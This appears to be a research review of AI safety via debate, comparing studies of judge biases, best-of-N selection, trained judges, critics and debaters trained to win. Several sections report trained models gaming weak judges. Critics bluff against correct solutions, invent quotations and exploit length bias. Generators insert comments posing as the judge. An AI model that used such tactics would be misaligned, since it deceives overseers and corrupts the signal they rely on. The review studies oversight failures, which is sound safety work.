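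Khan and colleagues ran into this problem with length. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but their arguments also became much longer. GPT-4-Turbo preferred long arguments even when they were worse, so the researchers could not tell whether the revisions had improved the arguments until they imposed word limits. People may have a milder preference for length. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge.

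More seriously, the language-model judge ignored the verification labels on quotations when given the first prompts. As long as it did, best-of-N would not have rejected a draft for containing an invented quotation. The researchers fixed this by explaining the quotation system more explicitly and telling the judge to consider it while reasoning.

The judge's preference for an answer in a certain position was easier to handle by having it judge each debate in both orders. When swapping the answers changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict, its confidence was lower on average, but it was still above 98% in about a quarter of these cases. The researchers had expected it to be close to 50% whenever the verdict changed. A developer therefore can't rely on this judge's confidence to find the verdicts that need rechecking.

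Human judges were underconfident instead, which is safer. When Khan and colleagues kept only the human verdicts on finished debates that were given with at least 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on them was 94%. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining verdicts would not have helped this much if everyone had made the same mistakes. But each judge read a different debate on the question, so some of the gain may come from averaging out the debaters' mistakes.

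People do share some weaknesses, though. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories. They rewrote one side's later speeches in a slanted style and left the other side's speeches unchanged. The slanted side might repeat an early claim to anchor the judge, use fallacies, add professional jargon or write more. Then 369 people each judged one debate without having read the original story.

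Slanting a side's speeches moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers slanted the guilty and innocent suspects' cases equally often. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, with the largest for extra length, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of participants could identify the slanted side, and those who could were less likely to choose it.

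Liu and colleagues also found that judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the speaking order was the same in every version of a story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the two in which the correct side spoke second may have been harder.

The study never had both sides use a slanted style, so we can't tell whether the effects would cancel in self-play. It also gave participants no tool for checking quotations and much less training than Khan and colleagues' judges had. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave explanations. They may simply have been more careful readers, but the result fits the earlier finding that judges do best when they rely on quotations.

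### Whether the effect carries over to other judges

Khan and colleagues report that more persuasive debaters also help judges whose preferences the selection did not target. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, but most of the variation in ratings came from differences between the underlying models. The table compares how the three judges rated the same tournament debates, to show how much of the gain from selection carried over to these judges. It gives the first debater's lead in rating points, calculated from each match separately.

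| Match | Judge: GPT-4-Turbo | Judge: Claude 2.1 | Judge: GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 against plain | 214 | 171 | 102 |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 against plain | 70 | 60 | 34 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 against best-of-4 | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Plain GPT-4-Turbo against plain Claude 2.1 | 58 | 76 | 55 |

GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments. In the first two matches, the lead with Claude 2.1 as judge was at least 80% as large as with GPT-4-Turbo, and with GPT-3.5-Turbo it was about half as large. The third match shows no clear pattern, but its gaps are too small to tell us much.

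In the last row, the only tournament match between two plain debaters with no selection, the gap was almost the same whether GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo judged. This suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo's smaller gaps elsewhere don't arise just because it is a less discerning judge. Some of what best-of-N added was therefore probably specific to GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, though one match is weak evidence.

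The simple model above predicts a loss of this kind. If a second judge values evidence as much as the first but likes a different style, only 1/(1 + b²) of the gain remains with the second judge, which is 80% when b is 0.5 and 50% when b is 1.

The link between ratings and accuracy had also weakened when GPT-4-Base selected the arguments for GPT-4-Turbo to judge. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the two models' different preferences and recommend using the same model for both roles. They argue that their general claim still holds because accuracy rose with ratings for all three judges.

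That is a fair defence of the trend across debaters, but it doesn't show that selecting drafts for one judge helps another equally. GPT-4-Base may also have selected drafts poorly. In a separate test of confidence, its position bias was so strong that it always chose the first answer. A constant preference for one position would not change the ranking of drafts that all defend the same answer, but it may make their scores less sensitive to quality.

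This matters to a developer who uses a cheap model in place of a more expensive judge, such as a person. The better evidence should help the final judge much more than the style the model prefers, and human verdicts on the lower-rated debaters already suggested that people and models have different tastes. But misleading tactics that work on models can also work on people. Liu and colleagues kept a slanted debate only if at least one of six language models changed its verdict towards the slanted side and none changed away from it. The debates selected this way also swayed people.

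### Training the judge

A developer could also improve the judge. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Training it to give only the correct answer raised its accuracy to about the level of Claude 2.1, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy rose by about six percentage points when its prompt included two to four example debates.

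George tested a trained judge without any hidden text in the LessWrong post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option for one debater to defend. George fine-tuned one set of judges on 500 debates between copies of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and a "blind" set on the same 500 questions without the debates.

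For both GPT-3.5 and the small model GPT-4o mini, judges trained on debates were about six percentage points more accurate than blind judges. When GPT-4o judged debates between copies of itself, there was no significant difference. George then had the trained GPT-3.5 judge assess debaters of different strengths, and the judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

Valentine had hoped to see this trend outside QuALITY, even if debate did not beat the judge alone. George found roughly this result with the untrained GPT-3.5 judge. Debate never raised this judge's accuracy to the blind judge's level, but the debaters ranked in a similar order. The comparison is a little unfair to debate because only the blind judge had been fine-tuned.

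A commenter suggested another explanation for the trend. The judge had trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it might be less accurate with weaker debaters only because their arguments were less familiar. Against this, the order was similar with an untrained judge, and George reported that the ratings barely changed when an untrained judge assigned them. But best-of-4 selection did not significantly raise GPT-4o's rating, so the trend again comes from comparing different models and gives little support to the idea that making one model more persuasive would help.

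A judge trained on correct answers has to learn from questions whose answers are known, then apply what it learned to questions whose answers aren't known. Khan and colleagues did something similar with human judges, who during training saw the correct answers to easy questions about magazine articles but never to the hard questions about stories.

Letting a judge check a few facts can make its judgments worse. In *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters could put a small number of queries to a reliable source. Their failure rate was up to 7.5 percentage points higher than with no queries. Perhaps they gave too much weight to the few claims they could confirm, as judges can also do with a genuine but irrelevant quotation.

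### When the judge checks the critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked for what distinguishes judges that benefit from debate. It used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles in Elasky and Nakasako's earlier work. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic decided whether to agree with it, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

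The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1. An F1 score combines the share of solutions of one kind that the judge finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Macro-F1 averages the scores for correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge gains little by always approving. They also read samples of the judge's responses to see whether it had worked anything out for itself. The last two columns show how often it did so when its verdict was correct.

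| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
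| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was without help, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as if they were testimony. We can't tell whether the critic's ability or the judge's checking matters more, because there were only five pairings and the two conditions failed together. Both may just be signs of a more capable pair of models.

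Debate mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. (In training, Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge gained more from an extra rebuttal.) Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming tasks, so more computation alone does not explain the benefit.

An update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* added mathematics problems, where debate beat consultancy for two of three pairings. One of these was the gpt-oss pair, which had gained nothing from debate on programming. However, its judge did about as well when it saw only the proposer's solution (0.750) as it did with debate (0.746). Debate seems to have beaten consultancy for this pair only because the consultant's speeches made the judge worse.

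A commenter objected that macro-F1 could favour debate simply because judges approve fewer solutions after a debate. The researchers calculated that this would explain only about one point of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points for that pair and by about 11 for each of the two pairings on puzzles.

The update also raises doubts about how much the judges checked. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it classified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right but only 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The researchers suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 and 0, so this one did sometimes disagree with the critic. The questions that the critic gets wrong are also probably harder, which would lower the judge's recall on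 them too.

Elasky and colleagues did not vary how persuasive the critic was, but their results suggest when extra persuasiveness would help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge accepts 90% of a critic's correct opinions and rejects 55% of its wrong ones. A more persuasive critic raises the first figure to 98% and lowers the second to 20%:

| Critic is right | Judge accuracy, ordinary critic | Judge accuracy, more persuasive critic |
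|---|---|---|
| 85% of the time | 85% | 86% |
| 65% of the time | 78% | 71% |

A judge that can be persuaded to agree with a critic does slightly better if the critic is usually right, and much worse if the critic is often wrong. Here, the critic must be right more than about 81% of the time for the judge to benefit.

In these experiments, the critic was free to agree and had no incentive to win. The commenter who had questioned macro-F1 said this sounded more like a "scaffolded grader" than adversarial debate. A critic that must always object, as in the 2024 debates, is right only when the proposer is wrong. Such a critic would be much more dangerous to a deferential judge, and so would one that learned in training to exploit the judge's mistakes.

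### The same debater with different judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues kept the debater the same and varied the judge. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, on technologies such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. There was no hidden text and no tool for checking quotations. Judges chose between the statements before the debate and again afterwards.

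| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

People gained the most, but they started below the 50% they would have got by guessing. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points. People in the consultancy condition started at 51.3% and ended at 48.8%, so they could not have gained this way. The final scores differ by about nine points, but with roughly a hundred people in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points either way.

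Two other groups in the study provide some support. They also read a debate before discussing the question with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3% after reading it. Neither rise was significant on its own, but both groups started above 50%. Across the debate and human-discussion groups, verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all verdicts, so people again had some sense of when they were right.

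Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that judges do worst when their ability is either very close to the debater's or far below it. Gemma, a small open model, fits the claim about much weaker judges. The claim about closely matched judges is less convincing, because GPT-5.2 benefited even though it is a stronger model than Claude Sonnet 4.

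Prior beliefs may also be part of the explanation. When the researchers instructed Sonnet to hold a false general belief about a topic, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debate, while with a true belief it rose from 91% to 93%. Sonnet seems to have found support for its assigned belief in whatever it read. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same false beliefs, improved from 4% to 20%. The researchers told judges both to keep to their assigned perspective and to revise it for strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

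Since the debater was always Claude Opus 4.5, the study can't show whether a more persuasive one would have helped. But it shows that a strong debater can leave one judge better informed and another worse informed. Gemma's 47.5% corresponds to a correct-side advantage of about −17 rating points, so the correct side had no measurable advantage with this judge. For GPT-5.2, the formula gives an advantage of almost 400 points, but about 300 of those existed before the debate. To find out whether persuasive debaters will help a particular judge, a developer therefore has to test that judge with debaters of several strengths and record what it believed beforehand.

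## Training debaters to win

Training on debates can change a model much more than best-of-16 selection does, because it can turn a tactic the model almost never used into one it uses regularly. The 2024 trend might not hold for debaters trained this way. Two groups of researchers have tested this with hidden stories and assigned answers, and two more have trained debaters on mathematics problems.

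### Claude 2 debaters

Radhakrishnan described Anthropic's attempt in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023). Versions of Claude 2 debated QuALITY questions in a single round, so neither debater saw the other's argument. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

Each debater's reward was the natural logarithm of the odds that the judge gave its answer, so the two rewards always added up to zero. If the judge gave one answer a probability of 80%, the odds were four to one, and the debater defending that answer received about +1.4 while its opponent received about −1.4.

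The debaters' ratings rose during training, and best-of-N selection raised them further. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them and thought the later versions generally argued better and found better evidence. But judge accuracy was not strongly linked to the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak for such a link to appear.

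The update also explains the rise from 73% to 78% that Bowman had mentioned. Both figures are averages over all the debaters, taken at different stages of the judge's training, so the gain came from training the judge. A judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at about 67% despite training on the same questions. So at first the debates added only about six percentage points, which left little room for differences between debaters to show.

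### Training on the judge's confidence

Arnesen and colleagues found the trend that Radhakrishnan had not. Their debater was a small open model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo and then practised against itself in two-round debates.

The reward was the judge's confidence, so the researchers needed a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident, and it agreed with consultants 72% of the time even before they were trained to persuade it. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael had criticised the 2024 judge for the same kind of trust. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judges' verdicts and confidence levels from 1,611 debates and consultancies. About 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong, but the resulting judge was more accurate and much better calibrated. When it was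 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time.

Fine-tuning the judge also removed some easy exploits. In preliminary experiments, a debater with the wrong answer could raise an untrained judge's error rate by 10 percentage points by repeating the question and its answer at the start and end of its speech. This trick had no effect on a fine-tuned judge.

To create training data, one debater writes two opening speeches and its opponent writes one. Each of the debater's openings starts a separate version of the debate, in which the debater writes two alternative second speeches. This produces four transcripts for the judge. A second speech's score is the judge's confidence in the debater at the end of the transcript containing it, and an opening's score is the average confidence over the two transcripts containing it.

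Suppose, hypothetically, that the judge's confidence is 80% and 60% in the two transcripts with one opening, and 50% and 30% in the two with the other. The openings score the averages, 70% and 40%. Unlike in best-of-N selection with a dummy opponent, an opening gets a low score if the opponent's second speech exposes its weaknesses.

The debater learns from these pairs through a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better speech in each pair more likely while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. Standard DPO uses only the information that one speech is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference, through a target probability for preferring speech 1, with score r1, to speech 2, with score r2:

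target = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r1 − r2)))

The target is 89% for openings that score 70% and 40%, but only 53% for openings that score 70% and 68%, so the model learns little from a small difference that may be noise. The debater trained on these pairs without an answer key.

After training, the debater won 82.5% of its matches against the version trained only by imitation. Its win rate against the average version rose from 31% to 67%. When each version debated a copy of itself, judge accuracy was four percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the starting version (p < 10⁻⁶).

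This is the best evidence so far that making a single model more persuasive helps the judge. All the debaters are the same model at different stages of training, whereas most of the variation in ratings in 2024 came from differences between models. The judge never trained on these debaters' speeches, so it was not just getting used to their style.

Still, the gain in accuracy is small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. An 82.5% win rate implies a lead of about 269 rating points. At an accuracy of around 77%, a gain of four percentage points adds about 40 rating points to the advantage of the debater arguing for the correct answer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a win here depends on the judge's average confidence over two debates, which widens the gaps between debaters. But most of what the debater learned probably helped it defend wrong answers too.

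The p-value is too low to have come from a four-point difference on the 433 test questions with one debate each, so the calculation presumably included several debates per question. The gain on these questions is therefore well established, but its size on other questions is less certain. The gain appeared on both easy and hard questions, classified by whether the starting model chose the correct answer itself.

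### Both sides without rebuttal

Arnesen and colleagues used two new versions of consultancy to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of rebuttal. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately, and the researchers average the results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's.

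An invented example shows why averaging helps. Suppose a judge gives the correct consultant a 90% chance of being right and the incorrect one an 80% chance. In ordinary consultancy, the judge believes both and is right half the time. In ensembled consultancy, the judge averages the 90% with the 20% that the incorrect consultant left for the correct answer. The correct answer gets 55%, so the judge picks it.

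| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy, all versions | Clear improvement with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side | 68% | No |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side separately | 72% | No |
| Double consultancy | Both sides together, no replies | 75% | No |
| Debate | Both sides together, with replies | 77% | Yes |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage in this test therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other or the judge did not benefit when they did. This agrees with the 2024 finding that extra rounds did not help.

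The consultants became more persuasive, as the share of verdicts in their favour rose from 36% to about half. The judge's accuracy stayed about the same, whereas the judge in 2024 became less accurate. Because the consultants won about half the time, the arithmetic limit on accuracy in consultancy does not matter, so this comparison with debate is fairer than the one in 2024.

Training against an opponent can help even when debaters don't rebut each other. In a further experiment, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants to write a single speech, so debate and double consultancy looked the same to the judge and differed only in training. Consultants were rewarded for how convincing their speech was on its own, and debaters for how convincing it was compared with an opposing speech. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start. By the second half of training, they were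 more accurate with every version of the debater than with any version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the final consultant.

One possible reason is that unsupported claims look worse next to a speech with evidence. In the two-round experiments, trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start of training, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely statistically significant. Almost all the quotations in a trained consultant's second speech were repeated from its first.

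The consultants also seem to have learned tricks that worked mainly on their own judge. When an untrained GPT-4o judged instead, the debaters' win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the original judge, while the consultants' correlated at only 0.51.

These advantages may depend on the setting. In the project's preliminary one-round experiments with other models, double consultancy matched debate in accuracy and trend. Arnesen and colleagues warn that stronger debaters might still learn to confuse the judge with long, tangled arguments. The training was fairly light, with two rounds of DPO on a small model.

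### Judge accuracy and answer accuracy

Both of these experiments assigned the debaters their answers and measured how often the judge picked the correct one. But a developer who trains a model on debates wants the model to give correct answers. Kenton and colleagues, who trained debaters at Google DeepMind in 2026, say they would keep only the first answer from the debate once people are using the model. The important measure for such a developer is answer accuracy, the share of questions for which the model proposes the correct answer.

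Answer accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, because the incentive to be correct depends, as in open debate, on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. Here are two invented judges, for a model whose solutions are correct 80% of the time:

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Difference | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
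| Trusting | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 80% |
| Harsh | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 43% |

The harsh judge is wrong more often than right, yet it gives the model a stronger incentive to be correct. This combination cannot occur when half the answers are correct, as in the experiments with assigned answers.

### Critics that learned to bluff

Wells and colleagues (2026) found this kind of split on competition mathematics. One copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B proposed a solution and another criticised it. The judge was usually the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The critic was rewarded for persuading the judge to reject the solution, even if the solution was correct.

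The researchers compared debate training with training the proposer without a critic and with training it on the true answers. With the weaker judge, all three methods raised answer accuracy, and debate ranked between the other two. When Qwen3-30B was also the judge, the differences mostly disappeared, because it could already tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, whatever its quality. In a longer version of the debate, it learned to agree at first that the solution looked correct, then declare it wrong in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 training steps, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions.

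Answer accuracy kept rising anyway. The proposer can still gain by giving its best solution, even if the judge rejects most solutions. However, the published curves come from one training run per method, and the researchers had worked more on the prompts for debate than on those for the version without a critic.

### A stronger model and a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues ran the larger experiment. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and solved about two thirds of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

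A single model learned to write solutions as the generator and to attack them as the critic. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The generator's reward was the share of votes that called the answer correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. In the comparison without a critic, the judge read only the solution, which is an ordinary form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

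| Training method | Peak answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. The figures also combine three runs without a critic and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, while the result for true answers comes from a single run.

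Without a critic, answer accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the judge's approval kept rising. Training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This difference matters more than the two-point gain because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so cannot stop training at the right moment.

The researchers measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one. As the debaters improved, debate mainly kept this judge from getting worse, whereas in the 2024 experiments it made judges better.

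Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments posing as the judge or another participant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not develop the same habits, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

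### Did persuasiveness itself help?

Kenton and colleagues had generators and critics from different stages of training face each other, though they did not plot accuracy against Elo ratings. Generators became more persuasive until about 40% of the way through training, winning more often against a fixed critic. Their answer accuracy also rose until about that point, then levelled off. Critics improved for about the first quarter of training.

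Training the critic also seems to have mattered. In preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic worked no better than training without a critic. By contrast, Gould and colleagues had found that selecting more damaging critiques added little, but in this study a trained critic could adapt as the generator changed.

But a critic can also become more persuasive by exploiting the judge's biases. When the researchers set no word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer critiques, a bias that Khan and colleagues had already seen in GPT-4-Turbo. Kenton and colleagues report that answer accuracy then collapsed. They avoided this by penalising critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it somehow.

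Even with the limits, the critic was not honest. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did so. By the end it rarely did, because the reward favoured attacking. It pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capitals to insist that a solution had a catastrophic flaw. The researchers accept that a critic may lie as long as the generator's answers improve, as a defence lawyer argues for a client regardless of guilt. They are less happy that a short limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

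The bluffing got worse with a weaker judge. The researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words, which probably left it unable to solve the problems itself. The critic then invented quotations from the generator's solution and falsely accused it of misreading the question. Unlike in the hidden-text experiments, letting the generator reply helped. It made the judge's verdicts more reliable and raised answer accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. However, the generator's replies also used capitals and accusations.

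Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was much harder. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the generator fixed and used the answer key to reward critics in two ways. Critics that only had to classify solutions as correct or wrong learned to do so reasonably well, but those that had to convince the judge of the correct verdict improved slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. If a judge is harder to persuade with correct arguments than with long ones, a critic will learn to make long arguments first.

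Showing the judge a second solution did not replace a critic either. When the researchers asked the judge to choose the better of two solutions to the same problem, the generator learned to exploit the judge even faster than when it presented only one. In double consultancy, by contrast, comparing both sides had produced most of the benefit of debate. One likely reason for the difference is that double consultancy always presents one correct and one incorrect answer, while two attempts at a mathematics problem may both be wrong.

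Tricks that work on a judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the true answers, it did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap was much smaller when the reward came from a judge. They suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. The small generalisation gaps for persuasion in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* may therefore be less encouraging than they look, since a strategy for fooling the judge would also generalise well.

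### Why the two mathematics studies disagree

Kenton and colleagues found that debate reduced exploitation of the judge, while Wells and colleagues found that the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and judge most of the solutions, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues consider this limit an artificial handicap. In their own experiment at DeepMind, the model still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and finding errors. They also used more capable models and trained all of the model's weights.

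Wells and colleagues instead blame the rules of the debate. Their critic always gained from a rejection, had no incentive to be honest and spoke last. The same behaviour developed with both judges, though more slowly with the stronger one, and they expected it with other models and problems.

Each explanation accounts for part of the evidence. The DeepMind critic had the same incentives as the critics that Wells and colleagues trained and, in the main experiment, also spoke last. Without word limits, it took over the debate, as Wells and colleagues would have predicted. Hard problems and a capable model were therefore not enough to prevent exploitation. But the critics that Wells and colleagues trained relied on harsh language and timing, so a word limit alone might not have stopped them. The judge in their main runs was also a small model that gave way easily to strong language.

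The two studies differ in the model, the judge, the problems and the length of the critiques, so we cannot tell which difference matters most. Wells and colleagues could rerun their experiment with a 100-word limit, and Kenton and colleagues could try easier problems. The studies agree more on answer accuracy than their descriptions suggest. In both, when the judge was weaker than the debaters, training with a critic produced better answers than training without one.

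Wells and colleagues suggest penalising a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Another idea is to replace the single judge with a jury, so that a trick has to work on several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested juries of three to seven members. For people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it with weighted voting. For language models, no way of combining judges significantly improved accuracy, even with larger juries. The study did not train its debaters, so it cannot show whether a jury would be harder to exploit than a single judge.
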